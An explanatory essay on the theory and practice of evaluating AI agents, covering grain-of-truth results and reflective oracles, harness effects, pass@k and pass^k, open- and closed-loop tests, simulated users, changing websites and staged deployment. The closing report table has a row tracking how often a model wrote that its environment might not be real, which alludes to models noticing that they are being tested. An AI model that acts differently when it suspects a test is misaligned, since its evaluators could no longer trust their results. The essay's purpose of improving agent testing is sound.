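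Even if an agent gives its rival's real policy only a very small prior probability, this can limit how often the rival surprises it. Suppose the prior is one in a million and the policy never randomises. The probability the agent assigns to the rival's whole sequence of moves can then never fall below one in a million. Each move that the agent thought no more than 50 percent likely at least halves that probability. This can happen at most 19 times, however long the game lasts, because 20 halvings would take the probability below one in a million.

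In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that a grain of truth leads to stable behaviour when players repeat a known game forever, see each other's moves and always choose the best response to their beliefs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) restates the result: if every player has a grain of truth, play eventually comes as close as one likes to an equilibrium. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs. The result covers only predictions of moves that occur, so a player may still be wrong about how a rival would have answered a move that nobody made.

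Sets of policies with this property are hard to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The set contains every policy that cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about this set is also in the set. If tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the set loses this property because the best response may then be outside it.

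The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this difficulty is general. Matching pennies illustrates the core of the argument. Suppose the matcher never randomises and always shows the side it thinks the other player is more likely to show, while its opponent works out the matcher's next move and shows the opposite side. The opponent wins every round. If the matcher had started by giving the opponent's policy a probability above zero, it would have learned to predict those moves and begun to match them. It must therefore have given the policy a probability of zero, even though the policy is just its own with the sides swapped. A player like this can't both respond optimally and be able to learn every policy in a set that includes such simple variations on its own.

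### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers only whether a given program, on a given input, will output 1 with a probability above p. The program may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

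Random answers let the oracle handle a program designed to contradict it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be false. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes with probability one half, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, which is the only case in which random answers are allowed. The airport crowd with evenly spread limits had the same solution, because its response was 1 − P and the only correct forecast was one half.

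Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to build a set of policies that includes everything an ordinary program could do and the best responses to beliefs about the set. The opponent that swaps the matcher's moves is no longer a problem, because a player that finds both sides equally good can randomise, and nobody can win every round against a random player.

A grain of truth is still not enough if the agents also have to learn the rules of the game. An agent that suspects an action would do permanent damage may never try it, and so never learn that it is harmless. Leike and colleagues therefore study agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities set by its beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Their main result is that these agents approach an equilibrium even in a game they initially don't know. Wyeth and colleagues point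 out that this result left Kalai and Lehrer's original problem without a full proof. They supply one for purely Bayesian players in a known repeated game, and extend the method to games with more than two actions.

Both papers show that the policies are limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that gets closer and closer to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. For example, a program can guess whether another program will run forever by answering "yes" until the other program stops, then changing its answer to "no". The answer is eventually right and stays right, but while the other program is still running, nobody can know whether "yes" is final. A booking agent with three minutes to act can't use this kind of guarantee.

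Approximating the oracle also takes an enormous amount of work. Leike and colleagues do it with a series of tables, each covering more questions than the last and giving the answers in finer steps. A table for only the first ten questions, with answers in steps of 1/1,024, can be filled in about 10³⁰ ways. The theory also requires all the agents to consult the same oracle, and Demski and Garrabrant note that it gives the agents unlimited processing power. The theory provides strong evidence that agents can in principle hold consistent beliefs about one another, but almost none about what two pricing programs will do.

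Real agents don't need an oracle to predict a pricing program that follows a fixed formula. Prediction becomes circular only when each agent adapts to what it expects the other to do.

### What is impossible, impractical or unnecessary

Some of these limits would apply to any agent. No agent can store every detail of an environment larger than itself if the details have no pattern, confirm by observation that it has missed nothing, or correctly tell someone what they will do if they always do the opposite of what they are told. No program can predict every other program, because for each one there is another that does the opposite of what it predicts. An agent could still know a small, closed environment completely. For example, a program that plays noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent whose code it has read can know every position, every rule and every reply. But complete knowledge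 is impossible in any environment that includes the open internet and the people who use it.

Other limits are practical. Faster computers would let an agent work out more of the consequences of rules it already knows, and a forecaster would learn more about how people respond by running more experiments. But when the environment drifts, some error remains no matter how long the agent learns, because its older data keep going out of date.

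Many decisions don't need this knowledge. An agent can make a robust choice, an action that does reasonably well under each of several models instead of the best action under one. Suppose a traveller needs a seat by tomorrow, and the booking agent doesn't know whether the fare will fall, the fare will rise or the flight will sell out overnight. The agent can buy now, wait, or pay a fee worth 10 points to hold the seat at today's fare. The table shows each action's value in points under each model.

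| Action | Fare falls | Fare rises | Flight sells out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | −100 |
| Hold the seat | 90 | 50 | 50 |

One common rule is to choose the action with the best worst case, which here is buying now. Another is to choose the action whose largest shortfall from the best action under the same model is smallest. Holding the seat falls at most 10 points short, compared with 40 for buying now and 160 for waiting, so the second rule selects holding. The rules give different results because the first leaves out the money the agent could save if the fare falls.

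The agent can decide using only a rough estimate of the chance of a lower fare. If that chance is between 25 and 50 percent, holding the seat has the highest expected value, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two models. The agent doesn't need to know whether flights on this route more often sell out or become more expensive, or why.

A weakness of robust choice is that somebody has to write the list of models. If the list includes a fraudulent website that keeps every payment, an agent following the worst-case rule may never book anything. Giving that model a small probability solves this, but the agent then has to judge how small. A model that nobody thought of is more dangerous. For example, the hold might expire after six hours instead of a day, in which case the action that looked safest would lose the seat. An agent can reduce this risk by preferring steps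 it can undo and by checking early whether events fit any of its models. If the hold has gone after six hours, which none of the three models predicted, the agent should stop relying on them.

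## Testing agents in environments that change and respond

Suppose a developer tests a flight-booking agent on 200 tasks in a copy of an airline's website, and it succeeds in 90 percent of them. The argument that this score is not enough has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A score depends on the model, the harness, the way the environment behaves and the other agents present.
2. In deployment, at least one of these differs from the test.
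3. A score from one fixed setting therefore doesn't by itself predict how well the agent will do in deployment.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Agents' scores have changed when researchers altered the agents' tools or let time pass while the agents were thinking. Harnesses and partners also have large effects on scores. The second premise is usually true of agents that use the web, but not of every agent. A program that converts files on an isolated computer may be used in the same environment where its developer tested it.

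The conclusion also holds only if the differences are large enough to matter, and some are not. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on customer-service and general research tasks. They renamed tool parameters, changed date formats and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20 percent. Most models succeeded almost as often as before. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered many models' success rates more than these changes did. The researchers point out that their changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice, so the result doesn't show that environments rarely matter. Testers therefore have to measure which differences matter.

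### What the harness contributes

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, twice per task. The minimal harness didn't retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The improved harness added retries and a compressed history, and the full harness also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

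| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0 points. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Their experiment was bound to favour that view, because they chose models with similar scores and very different harnesses. It is still good evidence that readers need to know the harness before they credit a score to the model.

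They propose two fair ways to compare models. A tester can run every model in the same published harness, or test at least two models in at least two harnesses and report the effects of model and harness separately. Either way, the tester should publish a "harness card" that lists the harness's tools, memory, rules for retrying and stopping, checks on output, and the points where a person must approve an action.

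Customers buy the model and harness together, so separating them is artificial for a customer who will use the same harness, but not for one who plans to put the model into another. Some also argue that better models will need less help from their harnesses. Zhang and colleagues answer that harnesses have grown more complex as models have improved. This doesn't settle the matter, since developers may also be giving better models harder work.

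### Whether rankings carry over

A buyer choosing between two agents may only need to know which is better. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, report the view that individual scores fluctuate but stable rankings across many evaluations are a robust signal. If so, the buyer could use a fixed test to pick the right agent even when the test's scores are wrong.

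In the experiment with three harnesses, the order of two models reversed between harnesses in six of nine comparisons. Six is the most that three models and three harnesses allow, but three random rankings would produce six reversals 47 percent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the harness affects how the models rank, and the models may have been tied.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a better test, with ten runs of every combination on 500 software repairs. At the models' usual settings, Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in one harness (63.5 to 31.4 percent) and by half a point in another (34.9 to 34.4), and both models beat Qwen3-32B in both harnesses. But when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B by 4 points in the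 first harness and lost to it by 3 in the second, and both gaps are too large to be chance.

Rankings therefore tend to hold when one agent is far ahead, but a buyer has reason to distrust them when the gap is a few points. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best agent is good enough to use. If that agent books the wrong flight for one customer in ten, an airline may prefer not to use any of them.

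### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses fixed or recorded inputs, while in a closed-loop test the environment responds to the agent's actions. Suppose a developer has logs of 1,000 seat bookings by an old agent and wants to test a new one. For an open-loop test, the developer shows the new agent each recorded page and compares its next action with the recorded one. For a closed-loop test, the developer lets the new agent use a working copy of the site and checks whether it books the right seat.

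A log is a valid substitute for the environment only if the new agent's actions would not have changed it. The recorded observations must have been equally likely whatever the agent did:

P(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ) = P(o₁, …, oₙ)

Logs of past weather can be used to test a new agent because its actions wouldn't have changed the weather, but logs of past fares are unreliable if searches push fares up. Suppose the old agent searched once and saw a fare of 180 euros. A new agent that searches five times would have driven the fare to 200, but a test using the log would show it paying 180.

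The condition can fail even if the agent changes nothing, because the agent chooses what to look at. If the old agent never opened the page for the 7 a.m. flight, the log doesn't contain that page. A record of every flight at every minute would solve this, but not the problem of fares that respond to the agent.

Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, began as an open-loop test on saved pages. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *An Illusion of Progress?* that an agent on saved pages can only follow the recorded route. Its score can be too low because the test marks equally good alternative routes as wrong, or too high because the test returns the agent to the recorded route after every mistake. An agent that chooses correctly at 95 percent of recorded steps would finish only about 36 percent of 20-step tasks if it could never recover from an error (0.95²⁰).

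Logs are more useful if the old agent sometimes acted at random and recorded the probability of each action it took. The developer can then pick out the runs in which the old agent happened to act as the new one would, and give more weight to those whose actions the old agent was less likely to choose. This works for short tasks, but fewer runs match as tasks get longer. With two equally likely choices at each of ten steps, only about one run in 1,024 matches the new agent all the way through.

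Open-loop tests are still the better choice for testing single decisions, such as whether an agent stops when the fare is over the traveller's limit, because they take few resources to run and give every agent the same input.

### Success once and success every time

Agents can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Two measures describe this. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

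pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent has a 70 percent chance of success on each of five independent attempts (p = 0.7, k = 5), it has about a 99.8 percent chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) and about a 16.8 percent chance of succeeding every time (pass^5). The same agent can look almost perfect or very unreliable, depending on which number its developer publishes.

The right measure depends on the task. A programmer can ask for five versions of a repair, test them all and keep one that works, so pass@5 is relevant. But a traveller can't let an agent buy five tickets and keep the correct one. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that has to handle the same request correctly for every customer.

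To estimate these measures, a tester runs each task m times and counts the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k is the share of sets of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. With seven successes in ten runs, pass^5 is estimated at 21 ÷ 252, or 8.3 percent. Raising the observed success rate of 0.7 to the fifth power would give 16.8 percent, but this method overestimates pass^k on average because lucky samples raise the result more than unlucky ones lower it.

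Two very different agents can also have the same average score. One might have a 70 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt. Another might always solve the same 70 percent of tasks and never solve the rest, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both exactly 70 percent. The second agent is much easier to work with because users can learn which tasks not to give it.

### What 60,000 runs showed about chance

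Most published agent scores come from a single run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories from three open models in two harnesses, each at two temperature settings. The highest and lowest of ten single-run scores for the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points could be luck.

Setting the temperature to zero should in theory make a model produce the same output each time, but runs still varied because small rounding differences in the computation can change a word. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1 percent of their text. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

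Allowing five attempts instead of one raised success by up to 24.9 points. The gap between the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time was larger still. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average run, 52.9 percent at least once in five runs, and 15.5 percent in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been 88 percent and 0.5 percent. Its real results lie between those of the two extreme agents described above. It nearly always solves or nearly always fails many tasks, and its success on some others depends on chance.

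The study recommends running each task several times, reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the average, and calculating beforehand how many runs a comparison needs. If the average score varies between runs with a standard deviation σ, then detecting a true difference Δ between two agents takes about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark for each agent. The factor 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. With σ at 1.5 points, the middle value in the study, a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs and a difference of 1 point takes 36. For two agents and 500 tasks, that means 9,000 trajectories in the first case and 36,000 in the second.

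More runs reduce only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs. They don't show how the agent would do on other tasks, or next month. The models tested were also weaker than the best of late 2026, and all the tasks were software repairs. But Rabanser and colleagues found a similar problem in models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent solves the task. The score is 1 if the agent always or never solves it and 0 if it solves it half the time. Consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

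### Unfamiliar partners

When an agent has to work with other agents, its developer often tests it with copies of itself, which is called self-play. Testing it with different agents is called cross-play. Suppose agents A and B each handle half of a traveller's booking. A writes 4 March as 04/03 and B writes it as 03/04. Copies of either agent understand each other, but mixed pairs often book the wrong day. Their success rates might be:

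| | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90% | 40% |
| **B** | 40% | 90% |

Agents A and B would each succeed 90 percent of the time in self-play. If half of their partners in deployment are of the other type, each will succeed 65 percent of the time. A third agent, C, always spells out the month and succeeds 75 percent of the time with any partner. C scores lowest in self-play, but it does better than A when more than 30 percent of A's partners are copies of B.

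Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) found a milder real case in *The Collaboration Gap*. Two agents had to guide a single path through a small maze, agreeing on every move, but each could see only about half of the cells. Most of the 32 models tested did clearly worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the map. The copies could misunderstand each other, as when one gave coordinates by row and column and the other read them by column and row.

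When pairs of models had to cooperate in mazes, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of themselves than with each other. Most mixed pairs did no better than the stronger model did with its own copy. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. A cross-play table should therefore list each mixed pair twice, once with each model starting. The models date from 2025, and mazes are a narrow test of cooperation.

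Melting Pot tests how agents that learn by trial and error behave with unfamiliar players. It separates the rules of a game from the background population, meaning the other players in it. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), agents may practise the game beforehand, but the test puts them in new social situations with both familiar and unfamiliar players. The first version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 such scenarios.

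The Concordia contest of 2024 applied the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes how 25 teams wrote harnesses for the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes and negotiated alliances between villages. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged the agents on new ones, with background players the teams had not seen. In "visitor" scenarios, an agent joined a majority of background players and had to fit in with their habits. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the agent formed the majority and had to cope with a few background players. The best entries then played one another.

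The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Several participants reported much higher scores in practice than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have fitted the practice scenarios too closely, although the new scenarios could also have been harder. The low scores are weak evidence about current models, but the gap between practice and evaluation is still relevant because a developer who keeps adjusting an agent against the same partners could produce such a gap with any model.

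### Simulated users

When a language model plays the customer in a test, as in τ-bench, the tester is choosing how the other agent behaves, and the score depends on that choice. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shop-service tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

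*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Tests with simulators can therefore underestimate how well an agent would do with human customers, whose objections give it a chance to correct itself. They can also overestimate it, because customers who leave out details such as their booking number make the agent's work harder.

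Simulated customers are still useful for testing an agent quickly after every change and for broad comparisons between models. A tester can check the simulator by having people play the customer in a random sample of the same tasks. If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time with the simulator and 70 percent with people, the tester has measured the simulator's error for that agent, though the error may be different for the next version.

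### Websites that change under a benchmark

A benchmark on live websites tests agents on real changes, but its tasks expire. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web and found that 47 percent no longer worked or had outdated reference answers. If those expired tasks counted as failures, an agent that solves 60 percent of the working tasks would score only 32 percent overall, even though it is no worse than before.

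The tasks can also be too easy or too narrow. Reported success rates for several agents were near 90 percent on WebVoyager, a benchmark with 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues wrote a program that only ran a Google search and opened a result, and it solved 51 percent of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks. On their own benchmark of 300 tasks across 136 live sites, the best agent of early 2025 solved 61 percent. Most of the other agents tested did no better than a simple agent from a year earlier.

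Two runs on a live site may differ because of when and where they took place. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists geographic location, the time of the run and brief changes on the server as causes. Testers have found partial remedies:

- *RMSWeb* (2026) moves the dates in flight and hotel tasks into the future and runs all models in the same period.
- *Mind2Web 2* (2025) grades the information an agent finds, whichever site it used.
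- *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits its makers to regular checks by hand and to archiving every old version of the benchmark.

Testing models in the same period makes the comparison between them fairer, but to compare this year's score with last year's, the tester also has to rerun the old agent. *TimeWarp* (2026) instead replays past versions of websites, because waiting for live sites to change would take too long. A tester can then find out within a day whether an agent copes with a redesign that took place over years. The replayed site contains only changes that have already happened, so the agent may still fail on the next redesign.

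### Realism, reproducibility and cost

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between making a benchmark realistic, keeping it stable and giving it many tasks. Live websites are realistic but keep changing. Private copies stay the same but usually lack pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections. Both need a lot of human work, which limits how many tasks a benchmark can have.

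They use AI agents to build small websites, add such disturbances and check that each task is solvable. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed the check. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 75.9 percent. This approach reproduces some of the web's messiness at low cost, but each site consists of static files that keep only the tested agent's own changes, so no other user can buy the last seat and no competitor can respond to what the agent does.

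A fixed environment can also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. An agent that solved one of those 24 tasks correctly could be marked as failing, and would also seem overconfident if it had said it was sure.

Seeded events let a test include changes that others can reproduce. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. With seed 17, for example, a simulated stranger always tries to buy seat 14C at 10:04, so every agent faces the same event. Using the same seeds for two agents also reduces the number of runs needed to compare them. If luck in the environment causes three quarters of the variance in each agent's scores, and affects both equally, the comparison needs a quarter as many runs as it would with different seeds.

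Each source of change needs its own seeded random sequence, or one extra search by an agent could shift every later event. The seed should fix whether the stranger tries to buy the seat, but not whether the purchase succeeds, since the agent may have taken the seat by then. Rivals that respond to the agent should follow rules rather than a fixed script. The tester should also keep some seeds secret, because developers may tune their agents to the published ones.

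Controlled perturbations keep the task the same and change one feature of the environment, such as a date format, the speed of a page or the chance that a tool fails. Testers divide the success rate after the change by the rate before it to measure how sensitive the agent is to that feature. If an agent's success rate falls from 80 to 60 percent when pages load slowly but stays at 80 when dates change format, its developer knows to improve how it handles slow pages. But testers have to think of each change themselves, and testing one change at a time can miss failures caused by combinations, such as a slow page that shows an old fare.

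A sensible plan is to run cheap fixed tests after every change to the agent, seeded closed-loop tests before a release, and a smaller number of tests on live sites and with real people to check that the simulations are still accurate.

### Staged release and monitoring

The last part of the test takes place in deployment, through a staged release in which a company gives the agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent should meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from an isolated trial to real use, with stricter requirements if no person reviews its actions. El Filali and Bedar likewise want companies to use test results to decide when to extend an agent's role or withdraw it.

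A booking agent might first run in shadow mode, where it receives real requests and proposes actions that nobody carries out. This is an open-loop test on fresh data, so it can reveal misread requests but not how the airline or its rivals would respond. The agent could then make bookings that a person approves. After that, it could make cheap, refundable bookings on its own for 1 percent of customers, and later for more.

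Small stages provide only limited evidence about rare failures. If the agent makes 300 bookings without a serious error, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of serious errors is below about 1 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 bookings without a serious error. A trial with 1 percent of customers will also miss problems that appear only when many copies of the agent compete for the same seats. The company could look for those problems by simulating full-scale use, or by giving the agent to every customer on one route.

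During each stage, the company should keep some randomly chosen customers on the old system, so that it can tell failures caused by the agent from those caused by, say, a busy holiday week. Repeating a fixed test every week helps to distinguish between other causes. If live success falls while the fixed test score stays the same, the environment has probably changed. If both fall, the cause is more likely a change in the model or harness, such as an update by the company that hosts the model.

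In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) recommend monitoring agents both individually and as a group, with signals that can halt them and return the system to an earlier safe state. Returning a booking agent to its previous version stops new errors, but somebody still has to cancel the incorrect tickets it already booked.

### What a test report should state

El Filali and Bedar count the task, the tools and the starting state of the environment as parts of an agent's input. If a report leaves out the tools and starting state, readers can't tell what the agent had to deal with to get its result. The table lists the information readers need, with invented entries for the booking agent.

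| Subject | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether it is live, copied or simulated, its date and its starting state | Copy of the airline's site from 3 November, reset to 100 free seats before each run |
| Changes | What changes by itself, how often, and whether time passes while the agent thinks | Each free seat sells at a rate of 0.05 a minute, the clock keeps running, 20 seeds |
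| Responses | What responds to the agent and what doesn't | Holds reduce the free seats; fares ignore searches |
| Other agents | Which models play users and rivals, and whether the developer practised against them | One simulated traveller and four rivals, two of them new to the agent |
| Harness | Version, tools, memory, retries and limits | Version 2.3, six tools, no memory between runs, at most 40 steps |
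| Runs | Number per task, average, spread, pass^k and excluded tasks | Ten runs of 200 tasks, average 90%, range 88–92%, pass^5 71%, four faulty tasks removed |
| Suspicion of a test | How often the model wrote that the environment might not be real | 3% of runs |

The "Responses" entry matters most to readers who want to apply the result elsewhere. They can see from it, for example, that the test can't show what happens when an airline raises its fares in response to an agent's repeated searches.

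The report should also state the conditions in which the developer expects the result to hold, which safety engineers call the operational design domain. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 21448, a safety standard that calls for defining this domain, detecting when a system has left it and switching to safe behaviour. For the booking agent, the domain might be single-airline trips with no more than four rival agents. The agent can't count its rivals directly, but it can notice when seats disappear much faster than they did in the test. It should then stop buying and hand the booking to a person.
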